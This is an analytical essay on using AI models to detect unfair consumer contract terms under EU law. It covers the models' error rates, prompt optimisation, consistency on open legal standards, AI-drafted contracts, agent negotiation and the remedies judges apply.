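Almost half of the test clauses were unfair, compared with 10.7% in the corpus they came from. The reported precision was therefore measured under much easier conditions than a monitor would face in practice.

A recall of 94.74% means that the model flagged 162 of the 171 unfair clauses. If those made up 68.64% of its flags, it flagged 236 clauses in total. It therefore wrongly flagged 74 of the 179 compliant clauses, a false-positive rate of about 41%.

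The paper reports a "subgroup" false-positive rate of 19.15%, which is less than half the 41% because it counts only clauses that the model wrongly called substantively unfair. The rate matches 45 such clauses out of 235. The 235 are all the clauses not labelled substantively unfair, including the 56 procedurally unfair ones. The 45 exclude compliant clauses that the model called procedurally unfair, of which there were about 30, judging by the other reported scores. An operator who wants to know how often the model will flag an acceptable clause therefore needs the 41%.

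The F1 scores also show that the model missed more unfair clauses with the learned rules. It caught 155 instead of 162, though it wrongly flagged only 33 compliant clauses. Recall fell to about 91% and the false-positive rate to about 18%. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 clauses at the corpus base rate.

| Per 1,000 clauses, 107 of them unfair | Prompt alone | With learned rules |
|---|---|---|
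| Unfair clauses flagged | 101 | 97 |
| Unfair clauses missed | 6 | 10 |
| Compliant clauses flagged | 369 | 165 |
| Precision | 22% | 37% |

These precision figures are probably too low. They are based on the assumption that every compliant clause is as hard to classify as the 179 in the test, which Badhe and Tiwari chose because they contained words typical of unfair clauses. An ordinary contract also has many sentences about passwords and customer support that a model would rarely flag.

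The reported precision is an upper limit for the full test corpus, because the test used all but one of the corpus's unfair clauses but only about one in eight of its compliant ones. Including the remaining compliant clauses could add false alarms but not remove any. Precision on the full corpus would therefore be between 22% and 69% for the prompt alone, and between 37% and 82% with the rules.

Juttu and colleagues tested prompted models on clauses in nearly the original proportions, which provides a rough check. The models' precision ranged from 29% to 43%, and their scores imply false-positive rates of 15% to 28%. The models and the prompt were different, so these results don't settle the figure for Flash-Lite, but they suggest that 41% is high for ordinary clauses and that most flags would still be false alarms.

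### Letting a search rewrite the prompt

LEDGER keeps the policy text and adds to it. Another approach lets a program rewrite the question. In *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) began by asking Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, whether a clause was fair or unfair to the consumer. The surrounding instructions described CLAUDETTE's types of unfair clause.

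At each step, the model classified 20 training clauses, summarized its own mistakes and suggested a better prompt. The program generated four new prompts this way and scored each on 200 clauses. It stored the prompts in a tree so it could return to an earlier version if later ones were no better. To save money, Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict whether Llama would judge a clause correctly under a given prompt. This cut calls to Llama from 888 to 88 per step, after an initial 15,000 calls to collect training data.

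On 3,784 test clauses, macro-F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.74 with full scoring and to 0.73 with the cheaper predictor. A fine-tuned Legal-BERT reached 0.85. The prompt found with the predictor was 90% accurate, barely above the 89.3% from calling every clause fair.

Judging by the scores, this search also raised precision but lowered recall. The original prompt found roughly 70% of the unfair clauses, and about one in five of its flags was correct. The 0.73 prompt found about half of the unfair clauses, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct. A consumer organization looking for clauses to challenge might reasonably prefer the original prompt.

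Under the winning wording, the model judges whether the clause might impose unilateral changes or liabilities, or compromise personal information, "ultimately favoring one party over the other". The wording doesn't specify which party, so a clause that favours the consumer fits it as well as one that favours the trader, whereas the Directive covers only imbalances to the consumer's detriment. It probably worked because standard terms seldom favour the consumer and the surrounding instructions supplied some of the missing context. It is a worse specification than the sentence it replaced, even though it produces answers that agree with the labels more often. Lee and colleagues caution that their small model was sensitive to exact wording and that larger models may behave differently.

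### Applying an open standard consistently

Neither of these experiments asked a model about good faith, the part of the legal test that leaves the most to judgement. No published study appears to have asked several models about it in several wordings. However, researchers have tested models on other standards that are similarly open-ended.

The most encouraging results come from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeated an experiment first run on 61 US federal judges. A passenger is seriously injured in a car accident, and the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. A court in Wyoming applies a rule that selects the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota applies a standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both people lived.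 The judges gave the answer the designers considered correct 52% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, half under the rule and half under the standard, and Gemini 3 Pro also gave it every time. Six other models, most of them older, ranged from 50% to 92%.

GPT-4.1, one of the weaker models, gave the designated answer every time under the standard and never under the rule. It apparently chose the state where both people lived, whatever the law required. Testing the standard alone, without the Wyoming cases, would have given it a misleading perfect score.

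Even GPT-5's result is less conclusive than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, since the legal materials allow a court to depart from the shared home state for several reasons. If they are right, GPT-5 consistently chose one of two defensible outcomes. That consistency is useful in a monitor, which should treat like cases alike, but it doesn't establish whether the model would recognize a case that called for the other outcome. GPT-5 also had findings of fact, arguments from both sides and the full text of the cited cases, none of which is available to a monitor that receives a single clause.

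Models agree much less when they are given a broad principle without supporting material. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models. The models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a principle requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

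One of the two remedies that helped was to tell every model how to read the principle, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed principles, though the best instruction varied. A specification for good faith could similarly tell the model to hold the price and the other terms constant and to imagine a typical customer.

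The other remedy was to revise the principle. He et al. had one model apply five principles under twelve reading strategies, and small edits removed most of the disagreement. But an edit can also change what a principle requires. One principle originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revision required it not to "promote or condone" them. A response that describes slavery neutrally could satisfy the revised principle but not the original. Most of the human reviewers did not consider this a substantial change in meaning. Replacing "contrary to good faith" with "hidden in small print" would probably also increase agreement, but the standard would no longer cover unfair terms printed in large type.

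A language model's answer to a question can change with the wording, even when the meaning stays the same. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a US judge, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to explore whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. The systematic study *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found that models gave inconsistent answers to variants of questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language.

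Models sometimes give different answers even when the wording is the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments. All three models sometimes named a different winner when given the same question again, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. These models are now old, and GPT-5's perfect record suggests that newer ones may be more consistent, at least on a question with a fairly clear answer.

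Measuring the effect of wording therefore requires subtracting this background noise. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this for 25 models that evaluate text. Each model judged an item twice under one instruction and twice under a paraphrase. On all four tasks, agreement between the two wordings was lower than agreement between repeats of the same wording, and on two tasks the difference exceeded the threshold the researchers had set in advance as practically meaningful. The largest effect, about three times the next, was on a task that asked for a rating from one to five. None of the tasks was legal, but an operator could test the good-faith question in the same way.

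### Choosing a threshold

How readily a monitor should flag depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a clause has probability *p* of being unfair, missing an unfair clause does harm *M*, and a false alarm does harm *F*. Flagging is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any clause with more than a one-in-six chance of being unfair, or about 17%. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls below 5%. The base rate of unfair clauses in the corpus is higher than that, so the operator might as well send a lawyer the whole contract, apart from clauses that are clearly harmless.

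The same reasoning applies to whether to use LEDGER's learned rules. At the corpus base rate, they would prevent about 204 false alarms per 1,000 clauses and miss about four more unfair clauses, or roughly 47 fewer false alarms per extra miss. This estimate assumes that all compliant clauses are as hard as the tested ones. If the untested clauses never caused false alarms, the ratio would be only about six to one, as in the test set (41 fewer false alarms and seven more misses). An operator who considers a miss less than six times as bad as a false alarm should add the rules, and one who considers it more than 47 times as bad should use the prompt alone. Operators in between need to measure both versions on their own contracts.

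Flash-Lite returned only a verdict, so an operator couldn't make it slightly more or less cautious by adjusting a number. Asking for a probability would provide such a number, but it may be unreliable. In three studies of reasonableness, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that eight models reproduced the general pattern of human judgements better than the precise numbers. A stated probability of 70% may not mean that 70% of such clauses are unfair. Scores from one to five could be even less stable, given the results from Bellibatlu and colleagues.

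A more practical method is to get several yes-or-no verdicts on whether each clause is unfair, using different wordings or different models, and count the "unfair" votes. The operator can check a labelled sample to see what share of the clauses with each number of votes are unfair. If 8% of the clauses with one vote out of five are unfair, and 25% of those with two, an operator with a threshold of 17% should flag clauses with two or more votes. Five verdicts cost about five times as much as one, and voting can't correct a mistake that every model makes, such as missing a refund right because none of them received the clause that contains it.

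The labelled sample needs roughly the same share of unfair clauses as the contracts the monitor will check. Badhe and Tiwari's balanced test set would be a poor choice because a flag from the prompt alone would appear to be right about two times in three, when on whole contracts it might be right only about one time in five.

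## Monitoring contracts that an AI writes

The detectors and prompts described so far sorted clauses that companies had already published. When an AI model writes the terms, a monitor can check them before any customer agrees to them. The Directive covers AI-written terms like any others. Mik (2026) points out in *Contractual Deepfakes* that contract law treats a text the same whether somebody typed it, wrote it by hand or generated it.

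### Drafting without a lawyer

Small traders were writing their own contracts long before chatbots existed. *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (Nenadic, 2026) describes how trade associations gave their members templates, and how online contract generators later assembled documents from prewritten clauses. Platforms also supply terms. Apple's default licence covers every app in its store unless the developer opts out, and close to a million apps use it. More recently, individuals and small businesses have started asking chatbots to write their contracts.

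Nenadic calls the evidence on how people use AI to draft contracts scarce, and nobody seems to know how many do so. The available figures are for privacy policies made with contract generators. Generators produced 20% of the app privacy policies in one study of Google's Play Store, and 18% of those on Swiss websites in research that Nenadic took part in.

A contract generator that assembles prewritten clauses is easier to check than a chatbot, because a lawyer could in principle review every clause once. A chatbot has no fixed set of clauses and may produce different wording when given the same request again.

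Williams (2025), in *Generative Contracts*, asked GPT-4 for 13 kinds of contract, including terms of service, using prompts that a person without legal training might write. Most of the contracts were a page or two long. Williams judged them enforceable and usable, though worse than a lawyer's work. A commercial lease left out subletting, for example, and a gardening contract oddly required the gardener to carry workers' compensation insurance.

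Gaps like the missing subletting clause matter less under the unfair terms test than in a commercial lawyer's review, because the law's default rules fill them. A one-page contract that leaves out a dozen topics may treat the consumer better than a twenty-page contract that covers them all.

### How good model-written clauses are

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) tested four small, inexpensive models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model drafted 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. Every request targeted one of 34 possible failures, such as an invalid term or a missing exception. The tests produced 8,869 usable drafts.

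Three language models assessed each draft on nine aspects, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation). They then ranked one another's assessments anonymously. The worst of the nine scores in the top-ranked assessment became the draft's overall score, so good grammar could not make up for an illegal term. People checked about a tenth of the results.

About 27% of the consumer drafts scored 4 or 5, compared with 22% of the business drafts and 19% of the government drafts. For consumer drafts, the share ranged from 14.7% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 32.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Gemini was also one of the three assessors, but its scoring is unlikely to have favoured its own drafts by much, since they had the worst result.

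The 27% is a poor estimate of the base rate of unfair terms in AI drafts, because the requests deliberately probed for weaknesses and one bad score out of nine was enough to put a draft in the risky group. Many of the defects are also unrelated to fairness. "Disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties" is a poor clause but doesn't obviously take anything away from the consumer, whereas "User waives all legal claims permanently" does, and it matches item (q) of the Annex. Narayanan and Singh did not tie the assessment to any one country's law, so the assessors had no specific default law to compare the drafts with.

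The main weakness in the consumer drafts was that they shifted too much risk to the customer, through broad disclaimers, one-sided powers to make changes, and weak remedies. The Annex covers all of these, so a monitor based on it would at least check the right clauses.

LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports better results from stronger models, though the study did not test consumer terms. It compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time. The tools averaged 57%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%. On tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools included an explicit warning in 83% of their outputs, general tools in 55%, and the lawyers in none.

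A monitor that receives only the clause may flag a term even though the drafting model had already warned the user that it was doubtful. But the user can delete the warning and keep the clause, so the warning doesn't make the term any fairer to the customer.

### Whether a model favours the person who asks

A shop owner who asks an AI to write contract terms might get terms that favour the shop. No published study appears to test this directly, for instance by asking a model to draft the same contract first on behalf of the shop and then on behalf of the customer.

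The closest study tested whether a model's advice depends on the type of client. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, Snell (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo 30 provisions of a commercial lease and asked how strongly, from 0 to 100, it would advise its client to renegotiate each one. The client was an individual, a small company, a large public company or a nonprofit. Scores averaged three to four points lower for the individual than for the others. For one provision, the small company's score was 39 points higher than the individual's. All four clients were leasing space for a business, so even the individual was not a consumer. GPT-4 Turbo is also now an old model.

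Other evidence is indirect and mixed. In the drafting comparison reported by LawNext, the human lawyers were better at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side, which suggests that the AI tools were less partisan than the lawyers. GPT-4o also tended to favour the employee when Wardas and Matthes had it review German employment contracts. But the consumer drafts in Narayanan and Singh's test favoured the trader.

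One possible explanation is that models imitate what they have read. Mik argues that language models reproduce popular wording regardless of its effect on the parties' rights. This is plausible for consumer terms, because traders write nearly all of the published examples, though Mik's broader claim that language models cannot reason looks dated. If models do imitate these examples, a model might write much the same clauses for a customer who asked for a "standard" rental contract as for the shop.

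### A request for rental terms

Suppose a bicycle shop owner asks an AI model to write the terms for an e-bike subscription that costs €59 a month, with a minimum term of twelve months. The table lists five clauses from the model's two-page draft, with the verdict a monitor could reach on each if it had the information that the customers were consumers and that Irish law applied.

| Clause | Verdict | What could change it |
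|---|---|---|
| The customer pays €59 a month | Exempt as a plainly written core term | Advertising that made the total cost unclear |
| The shop is not liable for any injury, however caused | Always unfair | A clause that clearly restores the liability |
| The shop may raise the fee at any time | Suspect under item (l) | A right to cancel when the fee rises |
| After the first year, the shop may end the subscription on 7 days' notice and the customer on 30 | Always unfair | Equal notice periods |
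| Only the courts in Cork, where the shop is based, may hear disputes | Unfair under *Océano Grupo* | Proof that the customer negotiated the clause |

But the request mentions neither consumers nor Ireland. Some customers may be commuters, while others may be self-employed couriers who need a bike to deliver meals and so are acting within their trade. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the German clauses from AGB-DE, notes that whether a clause is void can depend on whether one party is a consumer or both are businesses. The request's use of English and euros suggests Ireland, but a shop in Amsterdam that rents to foreign students might make the same request. If the Irish black list didn't apply, the monitor would have to judge whether seven days was reasonable notice.

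The monitor may not have the other terms either. The owner might ask for a single liability clause and paste it into an older contract. A language model could try to predict the missing terms, and some evidence suggests it would do well. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term that the parties had negotiated in real contracts and asked language models, experienced lawyers and lay readers to predict it from the remaining text. The language models were right 88% of the time, the lawyers 59%, and the lay readers about half.

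The other clauses in a draft evidently contain a lot of information about any one of them, which is a good reason to give the monitor the whole draft but not to let it guess. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. In a one-sided contract, a term that protects the customer, such as a right to cancel when the fee rises, may well be the unusual one.

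A good prediction also would not settle whether a term meets the requirement of good faith. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote parts of a contract to give one side more leverage, the models' predictions shifted accordingly. Given a harsh contract, a model will probably predict another harsh term. But the legal test depends on what the consumer would have accepted in an individual negotiation, which may be very different from what this shop would have written.

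### One clause in three settings

The monitor also may not know whether anybody will use the draft. The clause that sends every dispute to the courts in Cork is ordinary if a hotel company in Dublin is renting 40 bikes for its guests. Both sides are businesses, so the Directive doesn't apply, and the hotel can send a lawyer to Cork. The same clause is unfair to a commuter in Galway, because travelling to court could cost more than the dispute is worth. It harms nobody if a law lecturer asked the model for an example of an unfair term to show to students.

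This test does not apply to the clause when the customer is a business, but other law may. *AI-generated contracts*, a commentary by the law firm Moore Barlow, warns that an AI may draft a services contract that excludes all of the supplier's liability, and that a court would probably find this unreasonable under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The supplier's liability would then be unlimited. For the hotel's contract, the monitor should therefore record that the consumer test does not apply, without calling the clause safe.

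The lecturer's example illustrates the difference between using a clause and discussing it. Mik writes that a contractual document is only paper covered in words if nobody has signed or adopted it. By that standard, the shop's draft and the lecturer's example have the same status today. The difference is that the shop intends to offer its draft to customers.

A monitor has to infer from the request and the rest of the output whether a contract term is meant for use or for discussion. A full set of terms with a shop's name, a price and a place to sign is almost certainly for use. A clause is almost certainly for discussion if the output goes on to explain why a court would reject it, or quotes it because a customer wants to know what it means. A monitor that receives only the clause can't distinguish these cases.

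Some users will lie about their purpose. A shop owner, for example, could ask for "a teaching example" and then paste it into a real contract. The operator still risks little by believing them, because anyone who wants an unfair term can copy one from a published contract. Flagging every example would be a nuisance to lecturers, consumer advisers and customers trying to understand their own contracts.

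### Judging terms before anyone signs

Courts can review a draft that is ready for use even if no customer has signed it. The Directive requires member states to let bodies with a legitimate interest in protecting consumers challenge terms that a trader has drawn up for general use. Lawyers call this abstract review because it does not depend on an individual customer's dispute. In *Invitel*, the Hungarian consumer authority challenged a telephone company's money-order fee, and the Court of Justice held that such an action can begin before the trader has used the terms in any contract. The Court also approved a Hungarian law under which a ruling protects every customer who has the same general terms with that trader.

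A monitor is better suited to this kind of review than to an ordinary dispute, which would require evidence of what the salesperson told one commuter in March and whether that commuter got a discount. As in *First National Bank*, the monitor can assess the terms for a typical customer, here a commuter who pays €59 and can't change them. It still needs the entire draft and the applicable law, since the Court directed the Hungarian judges to consider all of the company's general terms together with the national legislation.

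Spanish law required judges to suspend borrowers' individual claims about minimum interest rates until a consumer association's collective case had ended. The Court of Justice rejected this automatic suspension in *Sales Sinués* (2016), partly because borrowers who sue individually are entitled to have all their own circumstances considered. Likewise, if a contract passes the monitor, that should never count against a customer who complains later. A fee clause may be fair to the typical commuter but unfair to one who signed after the shop said the price would never change.

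### Different terms for each customer

Abstract review requires terms meant for general use, but an AI model can just as easily write new terms for every customer. Suppose the shop connects a model to its booking page, and the model uses each customer's age, address and rental history to write a contract in a few seconds. One commuter gets a cancellation period of 14 days and another gets 60 days.

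The shop has only a weak argument that the Directive doesn't cover these terms because they are no longer standard. Under Article 3(2), the test is whether the consumer could influence the substance of a term, and a standard form is only the most common case in which they can't. The commuter with the 60-day period has a unique contract but had no more say over it than any other customer. The model also drafted the term "in advance" in the relevant sense, because it finished the term before the customer could respond, even if only three seconds before.

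An earlier case supports this emphasis on influence. In *OTP Bank* (2018), Hungarian legislation had replaced a void term in existing loan contracts. The Court of Justice held that the replacement also counted as not individually negotiated, although the bank had not chosen it. If a term that parliament inserted after signing can count, a term that the trader's own software wrote shortly before signing presumably can too.

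Asking customers for their preferences makes it slightly less clear whether they influenced the contract. If a commuter says that free cancellation matters more than a low price, and the model writes the contract accordingly, the commuter has had some influence. But choosing between two packages that the shop has already priced doesn't influence their terms, including the liability clause that appears in both.

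Tailoring can also make a term worse. A model that predicts which customers are unlikely to complain could give them longer cancellation periods. This would be a fairly clear breach of what Lord Bingham called fair dealing. A monitor could detect it by comparing contracts. If most customers have a 14-day period and a few have 60 days at the same price, the shop could evidently offer those few 14 days too.

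### When the customer's agent bargains

The case is harder when the customer also has an AI agent and that agent wins a concession. Nenadic treats negotiation between autonomous agents as a future possibility. So far, consumers seem more likely to use AI to enforce the contracts they already have. *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, by the blogger profhoffman, describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised the rent by $6 days after a complaint about broken laundry machines. The tenant had ChatGPT write a letter that cited the rent rules and called the increase retaliation, and the landlord had the machines fixed.

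Suppose the shop's draft gives no refund while a bike is under repair. The customer's agent objects, and after several exchanges the shop's agent agrees to a refund from the sixth day in return for €2 more a month. The customer now pays €61 a month and still gets no refund for the first five days. Was that five-day restriction individually negotiated?

There is a good argument that a term counts as negotiated when the customer's AI agent bargained for it. The customer's side asked for a change, got one and paid for it, and few consumer contracts would ever count as negotiated if that isn't enough. The Directive exists because consumers have less knowledge and less bargaining power than traders, and an agent that reads every clause and can compare 50 rival shops reduces both disadvantages.

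But the shop may have planned the concession. It might have instructed its agent to offer the five-day rule to anyone who objects twice, which would make the rule a second standard term for persistent customers. Similarly, in the Spanish *Ibercaja* case (2020), the bank renegotiated the borrower's minimum interest rate as part of a wider effort across its loan contracts. The Court of Justice told the national court to examine how the bank had presented the new term before accepting that the borrower could influence it.

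The customer could influence the substance of a term if a different proposal from them could have led to a different term. This would be true if, for example, the shop's agent would have considered three days for €3 or eight days for nothing. If every path ended at five days for €2, the customer could only accept or refuse. Limits on what the shop's agent may concede aren't enough alone to show that the customer had no influence, because human sales staff have limits too. It also matters whose agent dealt with the shop, since an assistant that the shop provides on its own booking page is hardly the customer's negotiator.

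A monitor may have better evidence of negotiation than a court usually gets. The gym in Vernie and Grabmair's example could not prove that anyone had negotiated, but two software agents can leave a complete record, which the monitor can use to check which terms changed and what prompted each change. It should check each term separately, because negotiating a refund for repairs doesn't mean the Cork courts clause was negotiated too.

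If the record is unclear, the monitor should assume that nobody negotiated the term, because wrongly treating a term as negotiated removes it from the test entirely. If the term was in fact negotiated, the assumption only leads the monitor to assess the term's fairness, and the €2 bargain can still count in the shop's favour then.

### Many drafts and no fixed text

Even if tailored terms fall within the Directive, they are hard to review in the abstract. Apple's default licence is one text, so a single review could find a defect that affects the users of nearly a million apps, but the bicycle shop's 2,000 customers may each have a different text. A ruling on one customer's text would not obviously protect the other customers, because the Hungarian law in *Invitel* extended protection to customers with the same general terms.

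A consumer organization that samples the drafts could easily miss a rare problem. Suppose the model excludes liability for injury in one contract out of 200. A random sample of 100 contracts would have about a 61% chance of containing no such exclusion, and the organization would need to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A monitor that reads every draft would see every exclusion, although it may still fail to recognize one.

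A monitor can also check the shop's instructions to the model. An instruction such as "keep our liability as low as the customer will accept" applies to every contract and is much closer to a term for general use than any one draft. Checking the instructions can help find a shared cause of unfair drafts, but it can't replace checking the drafts themselves, because an instruction isn't a contract term and harmless instructions can still produce an unfair draft.

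A monitor can also group the drafts by their effect on customers. *Biuro Partner* requires Polish courts to compare a clause with a registered one in the same way. That case concerned different traders, but the comparison should also work for one trader's many drafts. For example, the monitor could group "We accept no responsibility for accidents" with "Riders use the bike entirely at their own risk", and a lawyer could review them together. It would have to exclude a draft if another of its clauses restored the shop's liability.

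Grouping works less well when the differences are gradual. Cancellation periods of 14, 21, 30, 45 and 60 days have no natural dividing line, and each may come with a different price. The monitor then has to judge each combination of period and price separately, or the operator has to set a numerical limit, as Spain's Supreme Court did for default interest.

### What the monitor needs to know

The drafting tool can easily get much of the missing information by asking for it before writing. The shop owner knows who rents the bikes and where the shop is. The table lists what to request and what the monitor might assume if it gets no answer. These assumptions are suggestions based on the law, and the monitor should record each one.

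| Fact | Where to get it | Without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the customers are consumers | The shop owner | Assume that they are, if private individuals commonly buy the service |
| Which country's law applies | The shop's location, its customers' countries, and any choice-of-law clause | Apply the Annex, and give no verdict that depends on national law |
| The other terms | The full draft and any documents it refers to | Give no final verdict on a clause that another term could rescue |
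| Whether the draft is for use | The request and the full output | Treat a complete contract as meant for use |
| Price and alternatives | The shop's price list | Assume the normal price, with no discount for accepting the term |
| Any negotiation | The record of both sides' messages | Assume that there was none |

The monitor should record uncertainty when a missing fact could plausibly change its verdict, and otherwise it should decide. A clause that excludes liability for injuries to consumers needs a flag in any EU country, so the monitor can flag it without knowing which one. But to judge a clause that charges 12% interest on late payments, the monitor needs to know the country and its statutory rate.

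The contract prompt in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* has no "unknown" option, so the model has to call a clause compliant or unfair even when a fact it needs is missing. Adding "unknown" as a fourth class would be simple, but testing it would require new labels, because CLAUDETTE's annotators did not mark which verdicts depended on facts outside the contract.

Some evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that such caution helps. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on a benchmark of 2,000 questions about residential tenancies in New South Wales. They added safeguards step by step: retrieving only law that applied to the case, finding evidence before answering, checking that evidence, and answering selectively. Accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, but the share of responses with a serious failure, such as relying on law that did not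 apply or answering when the system should not have, fell from 20.7% to 5.7%. These figures are for all the safeguards together, so they don't show how much selective answering contributed.

A monitor could avoid every mistake by always answering "unknown", so its operator should track how often it does so, as well as how often its verdicts are wrong. An uncertain answer is more useful if it states what the verdict depends on. A shop owner can't act on "uncertain", but can resolve "unfair if you rent to private customers" because they know who their customers are.

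## Deciding what follows a flag

After flagging a clause in the e-bike contract, the monitor could warn the shop owner, ask for a missing fact, rewrite the clause or refuse to supply it. Legislators and judges faced a similar choice about unfair terms. They chose a fairly mild consequence for terms that fail the broad standard and left room for harsher ones in clearer cases.

### What judges do with an unfair term

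Article 6 keeps the rest of the contract in force where possible because, according to the Court of Justice, the aim is to remove unfair terms, not whole contracts. In *Pereničová* (2012), a Slovak couple who had borrowed about €5,000 and owed more than €11,000 wanted the entire agreement declared void. The Court held that judges cannot decide whether a contract stays in force based solely on what benefits the consumer, although national law may be more generous.

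The consumer does not have to argue that a term is unfair, as *Aziz* confirmed. In *Pannon* (2009), a Hungarian phone company sued a subscriber in its local court, as its standard terms allowed. She received an invalidity allowance and lived 275 km away. The Court reasoned that consumers may not know their rights or may fear the cost of a lawsuit. The judge must therefore disregard an unfair term even if nobody has challenged it, unless the judge tells the consumer about it and the consumer chooses not to object. In *Lintner* (2020), the Court added that if the file raises serious doubts about a term connected to the dispute, the judge must ask both sides for the missing facts or documents.

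A monitor can copy the duty to ask, but the consumer's right to decline is harder to carry over because the monitor warns the shop owner, not the customer. An owner who clicks "ignore" is turning down a protection that belongs to the customer.

### Why judges may not soften the term

A Spanish borrower took out a €30,000 car loan with late-payment interest of 29%. A judge in Sabadell found the rate unfair and reduced it to 19%, as Spanish law then permitted. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the Directive does not allow judges to revise an unfair term in this way. If the worst a bank can expect is a reduction to 19%, it loses nothing by writing 29% into every contract, because it collects 29% from borrowers who never object and still gets 19% from the few who do. If judges can only delete the term, the bank risks losing its late-payment interest altogether.

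In *Kásler*, deleting the exchange-rate term would have made the loan unworkable and the whole debt payable at once, so the Court made an exception and let the judge fill the gap with a default rule of national law. In *Dziubak* (2019), the Court refused to extend this exception to general principles of equity and custom, because no legislature had weighed the two sides' interests when framing them.

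Deleting an unfair clause can leave a trader worse off than if the contract had never included it. Crowell & Moring's *Unfair Clauses in B2C and B2B Contracts* describes the *Gupfinger* case (2022), in which a consumer wrongfully ended a contract. The trader's compensation clause was void, and the trader could not claim compensation under the default law either.

Some lawyers want a softer approach. Ruiz Arranz asks whether judges could fill the gap by working out what the parties would have agreed in good faith. The idea comes from a dispute in which a borrower claimed €160,000 from a bank after interest rates fell below zero. No two honest negotiators would have agreed that the bank should pay the borrower interest. For an unfair term, the same method might restore something like the Sabadell judge's 19%, since most borrowers would accept some charge for paying late. The bank would then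 have little reason to start with a fair rate.

### Terms that work without being binding

Deleting a term in court helps only customers whose contracts reach court, so in Article 7 the Council of the European Communities also required effective means of stopping traders from using unfair terms. Consumer bodies can take legal action against several traders in the same sector at once, or against an association that recommends shared terms to its members.

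*Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) collects American evidence that void terms still change what people do. In an experiment by the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin, participants could search the web and were paid for correctly saying whether a landlord was liable for property damage. When the lease acknowledged the landlord's liability, 89% answered correctly, compared with 72% when it was silent and only 32% when it contained an unenforceable disclaimer. In another study, about 40% of employees whose contracts barred them from joining a competitor said this had influenced a decision to turn down a competitor's offer. The share was roughly the same in states that do not enforce such clauses.

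Wilf-Townsend concludes that the law should penalize companies that offer clearly unenforceable terms to large numbers of people. A term is clearly unenforceable if its invalidity was obvious when the company drafted it. The company can have its lawyer check the contract once, whereas thousands of customers would each have to pay for the same advice. Public authorities could impose the penalty without proving that any particular customer suffered a loss, which is often impossible when the loss is a lawsuit nobody brought. Whoever offers the contract would be liable, even if a trade association wrote it. By that reasoning, the bicycle shop would be liable for a clause that its AI model wrote.

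Wilf-Townsend accepts that the proposal would make companies pay to find void terms, many of which do no harm because most customers never read their contracts. Penalties set too high could also make drafters overcautious. The word "clearly" limits both problems but creates another, because American judges have read a similar requirement in civil rights cases so strictly that few claims succeed. Wilf-Townsend replies that many statutes name the prohibited terms directly, which leaves judges less discretion.

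Anthony Sebok raised a more basic doubt in a 2023 review, in the online law journal Jotwell, of a related proposal to award punitive damages against businesses that use void liability waivers. He found it implausible that many injured customers decide against seeing a lawyer because of a waiver, since they probably don't know they signed one. Furth-Matzkin's experiment does not settle this, because the participants had the lease in front of them. The harm seems most likely when a customer checks the contract after something goes wrong, or when the trader quotes it to them.

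Sebok still wants the waivers gone and would discipline the lawyers who recommend them. The Killington ski resort in Vermont was still asking skiers to sign a waiver that the state's supreme court had struck down in a well-known case. But disciplining lawyers won't help if a business got its waiver from a chatbot.

### When the EU allows penalties

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) added penalties to the unfair-terms rules to strengthen their deterrent effect. Under the new Article 8b, member states may confine penalties to two situations, in both of which the trader could have known beforehand that the term was unfair. In the first, national law treats the term as unfair in all circumstances. In the second, the trader keeps using a term that was found unfair in a final decision in an action by a consumer body, much as Killington did.

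Member states may also let an authority impose a fine in the same decision that first finds a term unfair. For coordinated action against widespread cross-border infringements, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned, which is €400,000 for a trader with €10 million of turnover there. The factors for setting a penalty include how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, whether the trader had done it before, and what the trader did to repair the damage.

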